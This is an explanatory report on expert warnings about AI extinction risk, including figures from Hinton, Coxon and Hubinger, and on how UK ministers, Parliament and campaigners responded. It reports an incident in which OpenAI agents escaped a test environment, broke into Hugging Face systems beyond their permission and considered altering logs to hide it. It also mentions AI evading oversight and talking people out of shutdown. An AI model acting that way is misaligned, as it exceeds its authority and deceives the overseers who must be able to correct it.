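# Public expert warnings about AI risk and their effect on the regulatory debate in the United Kingdom

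## What is an expert warning about AI, and who decides AI policy in the UK?

On 9 September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10% chance of artificial intelligence (AI) killing all humans within a decade seemed to him "not an unreasonable estimate". According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

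An expert warning is a public statement by someone with recognised expertise in AI that the technology may cause severe harm. Since 2023, leading researchers and former staff of AI companies have given such warnings to British audiences in interviews, open letters and evidence to Parliament. Some MPs and peers have responded by calling for binding regulation, meaning duties that Parliament sets in law and a public body enforces. Ministers have so far relied on voluntary cooperation from the companies that build the most capable systems.

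### Speakers and claims

Where a speaker works affects what they can know and what they stand to gain. Independent academics have no product to sell, but they rarely see a model before its release. Current and former laboratory staff have seen unreleased systems. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the American developer Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic as the head of its research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), replied that Coxon was "correct". Company heads can change what their firms do immediately, but they also have the most money at stake in any rules they propose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in November 2026 that IBTimes UK's *Andy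 Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) summarised as a set of principles for legislation, including audits and independent evaluators. Some speakers have belonged to more than one of these groups, including Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023.

The claims also differ. Some concern harm that is already happening. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, cited effects on mental health and a false intelligence report that could have escalated into war. Others concern misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre said that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Still others concern loss of control, in which an AI system acts against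 the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it.

The same capability can appear under more than one of these headings. On *Newsnight* Hinton listed engineered viruses and devastating cyberattacks as things an AI system might do "if it wanted to", though people could also misuse AI to cause either. Two events in 2026 show why the distinction matters for policy. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In November, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to take services offline. The prime minister said that AI tools had enabled the attack, though investigators had not established who was responsible. Better cyber defences are an obvious response to the second event, but they do little to change how companies test and contain their own models,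 which was the problem in the first.

### Some terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change as new ones are released. Existential risk is the risk that humanity either dies out or survives but permanently loses control of its future. Hinton's 10% figure refers only to extinction.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors with little or no human involvement. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. The British government says people have not been removed from the process, but Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quoted the prime minister as saying on 30 November that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

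Politicians who want to "ban superintelligence" may want to ban different things, because definitions of the term differ. It usually means a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. That definition is hard to write into a statute, since a court would need some way of measuring such ability. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026 with a different definition. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026), the bill covers any AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, circumvent or displace the human authorities. A system could meet that test while remaining worse than people at much intellectual work. A bill before the US House of Representatives combines both criteria. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development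 pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), it covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or that can act to destroy or disempower humanity.

### Ministers, officials and regulators

The prime minister appoints ministers, decides which department does what, and has the final say on which bills the government backs. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led on AI policy until July 2026, when Andy Burnham abolished it within days of becoming prime minister. According to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the AI Security Institute (AISI) moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and Cabinet. Online safety went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation,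 Science and Trade (DBIST). The fact sheet does not list AI regulation separately, but Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* places it with DBIST.

The UK no longer has a technology secretary. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, holds a post shared between the Cabinet Office and DBIST. He attends Cabinet but is a minister of state, one rank below secretary of state. Early opinion on the reorganisation was divided. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that the prime minister had scattered responsibility for technology across government, while AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. On 30 November 2026 Burnham announced an AI Cabinet committee, chaired by himself, which brings some of the decisions back into one group.

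AISI is the body that knows most about the models themselves. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it now has more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Associated Press put the budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. The institute tests frontier models and advises ministers, but it is not a regulator and cannot fine anyone or block a release. It influences policy through advice, such as its letter of 29 November 2026, which Burnham read from to MPs the next day. *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (CNA, 2026) reproduced a passage in which the institute wrote that it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them. A letter from a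 state body to the prime minister is official advice, not an expert warning in the sense above, even where the content is much the same.

Enforcement falls to existing regulators. The Information Commissioner's Office covers data protection, Ofcom covers online safety, the Financial Conduct Authority covers financial firms, and the Competition and Markets Authority covers competition and consumer protection. A March 2023 white paper gave them five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom* notes that these principles have no statutory force. Regulators can use them to interpret their existing powers, but gain no new powers from them.

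### How a proposal becomes law

Only Parliament can pass a statute. At the start of each session, the monarch reads out the King's Speech, in which ministers set out the bills they intend to introduce. Ministers can introduce other bills later, but departments plan their time around the list. The speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills and, as Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) observed, no plans for further regulation of AI. It did include a promise to give a statutory basis to regulatory "sandboxes", in which firms can test new products under temporarily relaxed rules. Legal commentators on Mondaq do not expect another King's Speech before late 2027.

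A minister introduces a government bill at a formal first reading. Members then debate its principle at second reading, examine it line by line in committee, revise it at report stage and vote on it at third reading. The other House repeats the process. If the Houses disagree on the wording, the bill goes back and forth, a process known as ping-pong, until both accept one text and the monarch gives Royal Assent. A government normally has a majority in the Commons and controls most of the Commons timetable, so its bills usually pass. They fail when ministers drop them, when enough of the government's own MPs rebel, or when time runs out. The Lords can revise and delay bills, but under the Parliament Acts the Commons can eventually pass most of them without the Lords' consent.

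Any other MP or peer may introduce a private member's bill, which must pass through all the same stages without the government's help. In the Commons, these bills compete for time on a limited number of Fridays, and opponents can keep talking until the time runs out unless 100 MPs vote to close the debate. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the Lords, but it fell when Parliament dissolved in May 2024, according to Kennedys' *The future of UK AI regulation*. He reintroduced it in the next session, and it again did not become law. A bill without government support is mainly a way to make ministers explain themselves. The government has declined to support Sobel's bill, whose second reading was set for Friday 13 November 2026.

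A third option, for a member who cannot get time for their own bill, is to propose an amendment to someone else's, if it falls within that bill's scope. Such amendments are more likely to pass in the Lords, where the government has no assured majority, but MPs can remove whatever peers add. When the Data (Use and Access) Bill went back and forth between the Houses, they spent most of that stage on AI and copyright. In 2026 peers proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in a catastrophe. The Cabinet Office rejected the idea, telling BBC News that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off". An amendment can still pass without the government's support, but it would need government MPs to rebel in the Commons.

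Ministers can also make regulations under powers in an existing Act, with far less debate. For example, the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, allows a secretary of state to amend the Online Safety Act 2023 by regulation to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services in certain serious offences. The minister must lay draft regulations or report on progress by 31 December 2026.

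Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs, peers or both. They take evidence and publish recommendations, but they do not pass laws. They expect the government to reply, though it may reject every recommendation. In 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill. The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, questions the prime minister directly, and Burnham spoke about AISI's letter there.

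### The law in December 2026

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, but ministers dispute that this leaves AI unregulated. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* quotes Baroness Lloyd, who told the Lords in November 2025 that "AI is already regulated in the UK". Her claim is defensible for the use of AI. Data protection, equality, human rights and intellectual property law all restrict what an organisation may do with it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers self-driving vehicles, although its detailed regulations were still expected in 2026 or 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). Ofcom applies the Online Safety Act to chatbots, as RPC's *Part 1* describes. The Crime and Policing Act makes it an offence to make or supply tools for generating child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images. Even the rules on use have gaps. In January 2026 the House of Commons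 Library found no legal duty to label AI-generated content.

The law does much less to restrict the building of a powerful model. Narayan claimed at the Labour conference in autumn 2026 that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, partly because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese contrasted this with the view of John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought the minister was "overstating the position". Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and the usual consequence is a civil claim from the owner. Copyright also has a territorial limit. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image model after accepting that it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Copyright law therefore does little to stop a developer that has licensed data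 or a data centre abroad.

Developers are also not required to show AISI anything. In the Lords on 16 July 2026, a peer complained that the institute had no power to compel companies to engage with it (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister did not dispute this and replied that the government would legislate "where we need to". In October, under a new prime minister, Narayan used the phrase "wherever necessary". Neither said what would trigger a bill. The drawback of relying on goodwill became clear when Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the institute for testing before release. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office set out Burnham's position in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which still said that he had "asked" companies to be transparent and was "offering" them AISI's help.

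The nearest thing to a new law was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had not yet passed on that date. It would bring data centres and managed IT providers under cyber security rules and require them and other essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These measures protect against attackers, including those who use AI, but the bill as the government described it places no duty on developers to keep their models under control.

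### What can follow a warning

Attention is the easiest result to obtain, but it does not commit anyone to anything. It includes media coverage, questions in Parliament, and a rise in salience, or how important people think an issue is compared with others. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the growth in AI's salience since July had been "unbelievable".

A minister's stated position goes further, because opponents can hold the minister to it, but it may be a refusal. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back Sobel's bill, and the government answered that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

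New institutions and budgets change what the state can do. AISI is the main British example, and the autumn 2026 Budget put a further £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. But a prime minister can reverse such decisions quickly. DSIT, for example, lasted three years and was ended without an Act of Parliament.

Enforceable law is the hardest outcome to achieve and to reverse, since repeal needs another Act. To count as a response to a warning, a law also has to address the risk the warning describes. The image-generator offences are binding AI law, but they address a present harm rather than the kind of risk Hinton warns about.

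None of these results proves that a warning caused it. The DWP attack was a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. It came within days of AISI's letter and Burnham's calls to company heads. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) quoted Tom Ough of the website UnHerd, who thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get the prime minister "truly exercised". Hinton's interview had taken place nearly three months earlier.

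## What have leading researchers told British audiences, and how well founded is it?

Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures, an annual series broadcast nationally on Radio 4, a year before ChatGPT appeared. In his lectures, titled *Living with Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that engineers usually give an AI system a fixed objective, and that a capable enough system will pursue that objective even if they specified it badly. He wanted researchers to build systems that stay uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction. He also asked governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons by treaty.

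Hinton became the most frequent speaker after he left Google. In a BBC interview on 2 May 2023, he described a "nightmare scenario" in which chatbots like ChatGPT begin to seek power, as Taylor (2023) reported. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian researcher who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, told the BBC at the end of that month that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He wanted governments to register and audit the companies that build powerful AI. Both men signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that appeared the same week. Bengio has since chaired the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that the British government commissioned after its 2023 summit.

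Hinton's later interviews were more specific. In May 2024 he told *Newsnight* that he saw an even chance that, in five to 20 years, people would have to deal with an AI system trying to take over. The policy he recommended, a universal basic income, was meant to make up for lost jobs, not to address that risk. On Radio 4's *Today* programme in December 2024, he put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, according to Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat*. Proto Thema quoted his view that only government regulation could make large companies spend more on safety.

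Hinton returned to *Newsnight* in January 2026, when he told Paddy O'Connell that he was "very sad" about what AI had become and that people were not taking the danger seriously enough (Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) dates the interview to the 20th). This time he said the biggest mistake people could make was failing to fund research into how they could live alongside more intelligent machines. The News International's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns of humanity’s biggest AI mistake* adds that he had little faith in an off switch, because an advanced system might talk people out of using it.

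### The *Newsnight* exchange of September 2026

The best-known of these interviews began with an estimate by Hubinger. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that when Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Hubinger replied on X that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He also wrote that "the risk from present models is low". According to a Sky News report republished by Gaydio, he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

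On 9 September the *Newsnight* presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether he, too, believed that there was a greater than 10% chance. Without answering yes or no, he said the question was very hard because people had never before created beings that might soon be smarter than themselves. He said it would be "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1%. He called 10% a not unreasonable estimate, but immediately added that nobody knew how to make a sensible one. NDTV reported that Derbyshire then repeated the 10% estimate back to him without that caveat, Hinton said "Yes", and she said "Wow... oh my God."

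*Newsnight* posted those last three lines on X, where they spread much more widely than the qualification. The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) collected viewers' reactions, many of them to the presenter's shock. The word "reaffirm" in Semafor's headline, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), suggests a second, independent estimate, but Hinton was judging a figure that the presenter had put to him. He had named a similar range in 2024, though, so he was not simply repeating hers.

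The time period had changed, however. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider, quotes Hinton as saying on the programme that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer. It notes that he did not explain the change. The shorter period roughly triples the annual risk implied by a 10% estimate, from about 0.35% if the risk is spread evenly over 30 years to about 1% if it is spread over ten. If the higher rate lasted for 30 years, the total risk would reach 27%.

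A month later Hinton gave the Guardian a figure of 10% to 20% over the next few decades, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). That is compatible with his *Newsnight* answer only if much of the danger falls in the first decade. He probably did not intend the figures to be compared this precisely, since he told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything and wanted only to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening.

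Asked on Channel 4 News in November whether AI might really exterminate mankind, he gave no number but said there was "a significant chance of that", as his interviewer recounts in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). He wanted companies to slow down, and he did not accept Anthropic's argument that it should press on in case China gets there first. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that he compared the Hugging Face break-in to Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979. He said the AI equivalent of Chernobyl was still to come and might bring people to their senses.

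### What Coxon and Hubinger added

Coxon is a 27-year-old British mathematician who spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a very large amount of text. Both supporters and critics have called him a whistleblower. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reported that he rejects the word because he disclosed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers say to one another in private. His evidence is therefore testimony about what his colleagues believe, and it includes no test results that outsiders could examine.

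His claims were also narrower than some of the coverage suggested. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, he said that today's systems are safe for people to use. According to Stanciuc, he complained that the companies' safety work cannot withstand the pressure of the race, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He did not call the safety work fake. He told Andrew Marr in LBC's *Anthropic whistleblower warns AI disaster could happen 'before close of decade'* that a disaster within three years would most likely involve a biological weapon or a new virus. He thought robots were less likely to take control of society in that time.

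He overstated the case when he wrote that "the people building AI" earnestly believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the same thread he said that many OpenAI staff do not fully grasp the scale of the risk, according to the Czech trade site Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI*. The belief he described was evidently more common at Anthropic, where another team leader, Samuel Marks, said that concern tends to rise with seniority. That may be because senior people know more, and also because Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI and the worried ones stay.

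In his resignation thread, Coxon raised the possibility of "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). On LBC he called for international action to prevent an arms race between the United States and China, perhaps including limits on the computing power companies use to train models. British ministers could encourage such a deal but could not agree to it on either country's behalf.

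Hubinger's remarks about Anthropic's plans are more useful to a regulator than the percentage that got most of the attention. He wrote in the same post that the company was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He leads the team working on this problem, so he is well placed to know. An Anthropic spokesperson replied to Coxon by citing the company's safeguards, regular testing and research into the inner workings of models. Those measures exist, but they do not contradict Hubinger, who was writing about systems that nobody has built yet.

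### What a 10% estimate means

Hinton's and Hubinger's figures are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Someone who puts extinction at 10% thinks it about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. A car insurer can say that 10% of a certain group of drivers will make a claim next year because it has records of thousands of similar drivers, but nobody has records of past superintelligences.

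Such judgements can be tested when they are made about many similar events. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about ten of them. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to check the forecast. Ten years of survival would not refute a 10% estimate either, because that estimate implies that survival is nine times as likely as extinction.

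Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton as telling CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, objected in September 2026 that Hinton's number was not based on science or research, and that it was not scientific just because a scientist had given it. In his reply to the Guardian, Hinton said that nobody would get into a car after being told that it had a 10% chance of rolling over, and that the number was meant to show that the risk was serious.

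The comparison makes the stakes clear, but it makes the number seem better founded than it is. An engineer could test a car and count how often it rolled, but the risk from AI can't be measured that way. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the same gap between what speakers mean and what listeners hear. In a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while the public hears something more like an airline's head of safety announcing the odds of a crash.

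There is also a tension in what Hinton told *Newsnight*, because if nobody can make a sensible estimate, it is not obvious why 1% should be foolish. The best defence of his answer is that giving a figure as low as 1% implies confidence that people can control such a system, and nobody yet has evidence for that. A sceptic can reply that no such system exists yet either, and that ignorance does not justify any particular number. Which side someone takes depends largely on whether they think a new technology should count as dangerous until its makers show otherwise. Regulators treat medicines that way, and Mint reported that Hinton wants governments to check advanced AI before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration checks drugs.

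### Why the number does not choose a policy

Warnings of this kind often rest on an expected-loss argument, which multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. With a world population of 8 billion, a 1% chance of extinction gives an expected loss of 80 million lives, a 10% chance 800 million, and a 20% chance 1.6 billion. These figures are averages for comparing risks, not possible death tolls, because extinction would either kill everyone or not happen.

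Even the smallest of those figures exceeds the population of the United Kingdom, so someone who accepts the argument will want serious action at 1% as well as at 20%. But the argument sets no minimum probability. Even one in 10,000 gives 800,000 expected deaths, so almost any story about extinction could justify large costs unless the argument also requires some evidence for the probability.

Choosing between policies also requires knowing how far each one would change the risk. Suppose the risk is 10%, and a British licensing law would reach only a few developers and cut it to 9.9%. A treaty would cut it to 8% but has only a one in 20 chance of being agreed, so its expected effect is also a cut of 0.1 percentage points. Each option would save an expected 8 million lives. If the British law instead drove work to a less careful developer abroad, it might raise the risk to 10.1%, an expected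 loss of 8 million lives. If the starting risk were 1% and the proportions stayed the same, the effects on risk and lives would be a tenth as large, but the ranking would not change. The starting estimate affects how large a burden is worth accepting, but doesn't show which measure would work.

Hubinger and Coxon broadly agree about the danger, but Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and Coxon left. The case for staying is that if some company is going to be at the front of AI development anyway, it should be a careful one. In an interview transcribed in WYSO's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), Coxon compared that reasoning to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*, saying that each company sees a rival carrying the ring and decides that it had better carry the ring itself. Hubinger and Coxon disagree about how competitors and governments would behave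 if one company stopped, and no estimate of the risk of extinction can settle that.

### What surveys of researchers show

A survey can show whether the best-known speakers are typical of their field. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). In one version of a question, respondents were asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction, or to a loss of human power just as lasting and severe. Among the 1,321 who answered that version, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because a minority gave much higher answers.

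Hinton's 10% is therefore above the typical answer, but between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Hubinger's claim is much stronger than the respondents' estimates because it covers only the next ten years, while the standard question had no time limit and a newer version asked about the next 100 years. The question also counted permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

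AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reached 18,459 working email addresses and got replies from 15% of them. Such a low response rate could bias the results if people who worry about AI were more likely to reply, though the survey's name, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, gave them no special reason to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, that these surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The audience at a Harvard event on existential risk shows how strong self-selection can be. Before the event began, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%, though that question asked about "unimpeded" AI development and came more than two years after the survey.

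Wording is a bigger problem. When Grace and colleagues asked other participants specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI, the median was 10%, twice the figure for AI advances in general, even though a single cause cannot be more likely than all causes together. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that naming a vivid cause raises people's estimates. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that answers are sensitive to framing, and says it continues to ask its questions in several ways for this reason.

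Estimates of "catastrophe" are not comparable with any of the above. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts in late 2025 that used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. On current trends, the panel gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a bad enough cyberattack could count as one without killing anyone.

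| Who gave the estimate | Figure | What would happen | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, *Today*, December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Hinton, *Newsnight*, September 2026 | About 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None stated |
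| Delphi panel, late 2025 | More than 10% for each of 18 risks | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 |

Repetition can also make a number look better supported than it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 AI models from 33 developers the survey's extinction question. Models learn from human writing, including a great deal about Hinton and his estimates, so their agreement with him is not independent evidence.

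### Where other researchers disagree

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, regards any such probability as a wild guess but thinks AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". When Hinton gave his *Today* estimate in 2024, Proto Thema reported it alongside LeCun's view that AI might save humanity from extinction. If he is right, slowing AI down also carries a risk. LeCun also doubts that machines would want control. In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate evolved in social animals and that intelligence alone does not produce it.

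Hinton answers that an AI system needs no such drive, only a goal and enough ability to work out intermediate steps, which researchers call subgoals. Staying switched on and having more control help with almost any task. He told The Atlantic that a much smarter system would often take control from people "because that's the way to get stuff done". This is a better argument than the comparison with a rolling car because it rests on a mechanism that researchers can look for in existing systems.

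Coxon called the Hugging Face break-in "concrete proof" that an AI system can go rogue on its own. He said the agents had not been told to do it and had considered altering the logs to hide their cheating. Those are subgoals of the kind Hinton describes. But OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which the agents' task was to exploit software vulnerabilities. The incident shows that AI agents will exceed their permission and consider hiding it when that helps them finish a task. It does not show that they would resist people over a long period, or that they could succeed.

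The two sides are closer on present systems than the headlines suggest. According to Axios, the 2026 edition of the safety report that Bengio chairs found that today's AI cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do that, it would need to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Hubinger and Coxon also think the current danger is low, but they expect it to rise quickly through recursive self-improvement, which Hubinger said "is happening faster than we thought". Computertrends reports that many researchers put the risk of extinction far lower, some at zero, because they do not think AI is heading for such a sudden leap.

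*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses the evidence for such a leap. Programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at finding further changes. According to the essay, this does not demonstrate "a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence". Whether self-improvement leads to such acceleration depends on whether the gains shrink with each generation of AI. If each gain is half the size of the previous one, the total will never exceed twice the first gain, but if each is larger than the previous one, there is no such ceiling.

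Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had long expected progress to be gradual enough for researchers to make AI safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and he joined OpenAI's board and safety committee. His change of mind carries more weight than another warning from Hinton because he had held the calmer view, but it is still a judgement. The best evidence on whether the gains are shrinking would be records, held by the companies, of how much each model contributes to building the next one.

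## How do the warnings reach ministers, MPs and peers?

Politicians cannot inspect AI companies' internal records, so they depend on what researchers, officials and campaigners tell them. Warnings reach them through private advice to Downing Street, technical advice from AISI, evidence to select committees, briefings by campaign groups, and letters from constituents. Anyone can read the evidence that committees publish, but private advice usually becomes public only if someone involved mentions it.

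### Advice to Downing Street

Hinton told *Newsnight* in May 2024, when Rishi Sunak was prime minister, that he had been "consulted by people in Downing Street". According to TechSpot, he had told them that a universal basic income was a good idea, but the Estonian news site Delfi reported that the government said it had no plans to introduce one. His remark does not show that his warnings about extinction also reached Downing Street this way.

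Company heads also have this access. The Prime Minister's Office said Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on 28 November 2026. He asked them what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace of progress worried them, and what governments should do.

### Technical advice from AISI

AISI can report its findings to ministers without campaigning. In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd, then a minister at DSIT, told peers that AISI had tested more than 30 models. Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records her saying that the institute shares its evidence on the most serious risks with the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and other national security bodies. She said one of its priorities was to track capabilities that could help an AI system evade human control.

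Ministers repeat some of this advice in Parliament. On 26 January, a minister answering a question about superintelligence said that AISI had reported a sharp rise in AI capabilities over the previous 18 months and that further growth was "almost certain" (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*). The institute was blunter in its letter to Burnham that November, writing that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

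The public saw that letter because Burnham asked the institute to publish it. An adviser inside government can reach the prime minister directly, but has less freedom than Hinton to go on television if the prime minister does nothing. But AISI publishes some of its research, and people outside government can use it to argue against government policy. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, did this in a debate described below, quoting the institute's December 2025 report on the possibility of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

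### Evidence to select committees

Committees question witnesses in public, invite written submissions and publish most of the evidence they receive. In January 2023, months before Hinton left Google, Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, told the Commons Science and Technology Committee that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". In an interim report that August, the committee listed existential risk among twelve challenges for AI governance and urged ministers to put an AI bill in the next King's Speech. The speech, in November, did not include one.

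Cohen's warning may have influenced the report, but by August the committee could have heard the same warning from Hinton or read it in the one-sentence statement on extinction.

Some recommendations go unheeded for much longer. In the 1980s a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, when they could keep embryos alive for only two. In January 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones said that the Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee had recommended the same approach to AI eight years earlier, but "sadly it has not been followed" (Hansard (2026)).

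Campaigners can also appear as witnesses. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti lists himself and the physicist Max Tegmark among those who testified at a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament. In Britain, his organisation has relied mainly on private meetings.

### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI is a non-profit that Miotti founded and leads. It wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, and it began briefing British politicians in late 2024. Its staff have published detailed accounts of how they conduct these briefings.

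In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), the policy adviser Leticia García Martínez describes how she reached politicians. Just over a third of those she briefed were MPs, and about as many were peers. The rest sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She began by looking for people with an interest in AI, but that was slow, and contacting politicians she had no connection with worked better than she had expected. If they did not answer, she wrote again. At the end of each meeting she tried to ask for an introduction to a colleague.

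She found that 80% to 85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff at all. Technology companies often lobbied the politicians about the benefits of AI. Many politicians therefore welcomed a 45-minute briefing on the risks in which they could ask basic questions.

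García Martínez starts with the 2023 statement on extinction and its list of signatories. She advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because a campaign group's adviser lacks the authority to make it convincingly. She explains who Hinton and Bengio are and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Politicians read down the page, and some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She explains why the signatories are worried only after politicians have seen the names. If a politician suspects that company heads are exaggerating to attract investment, she replies that independent scientists and former employees have given the same warning.

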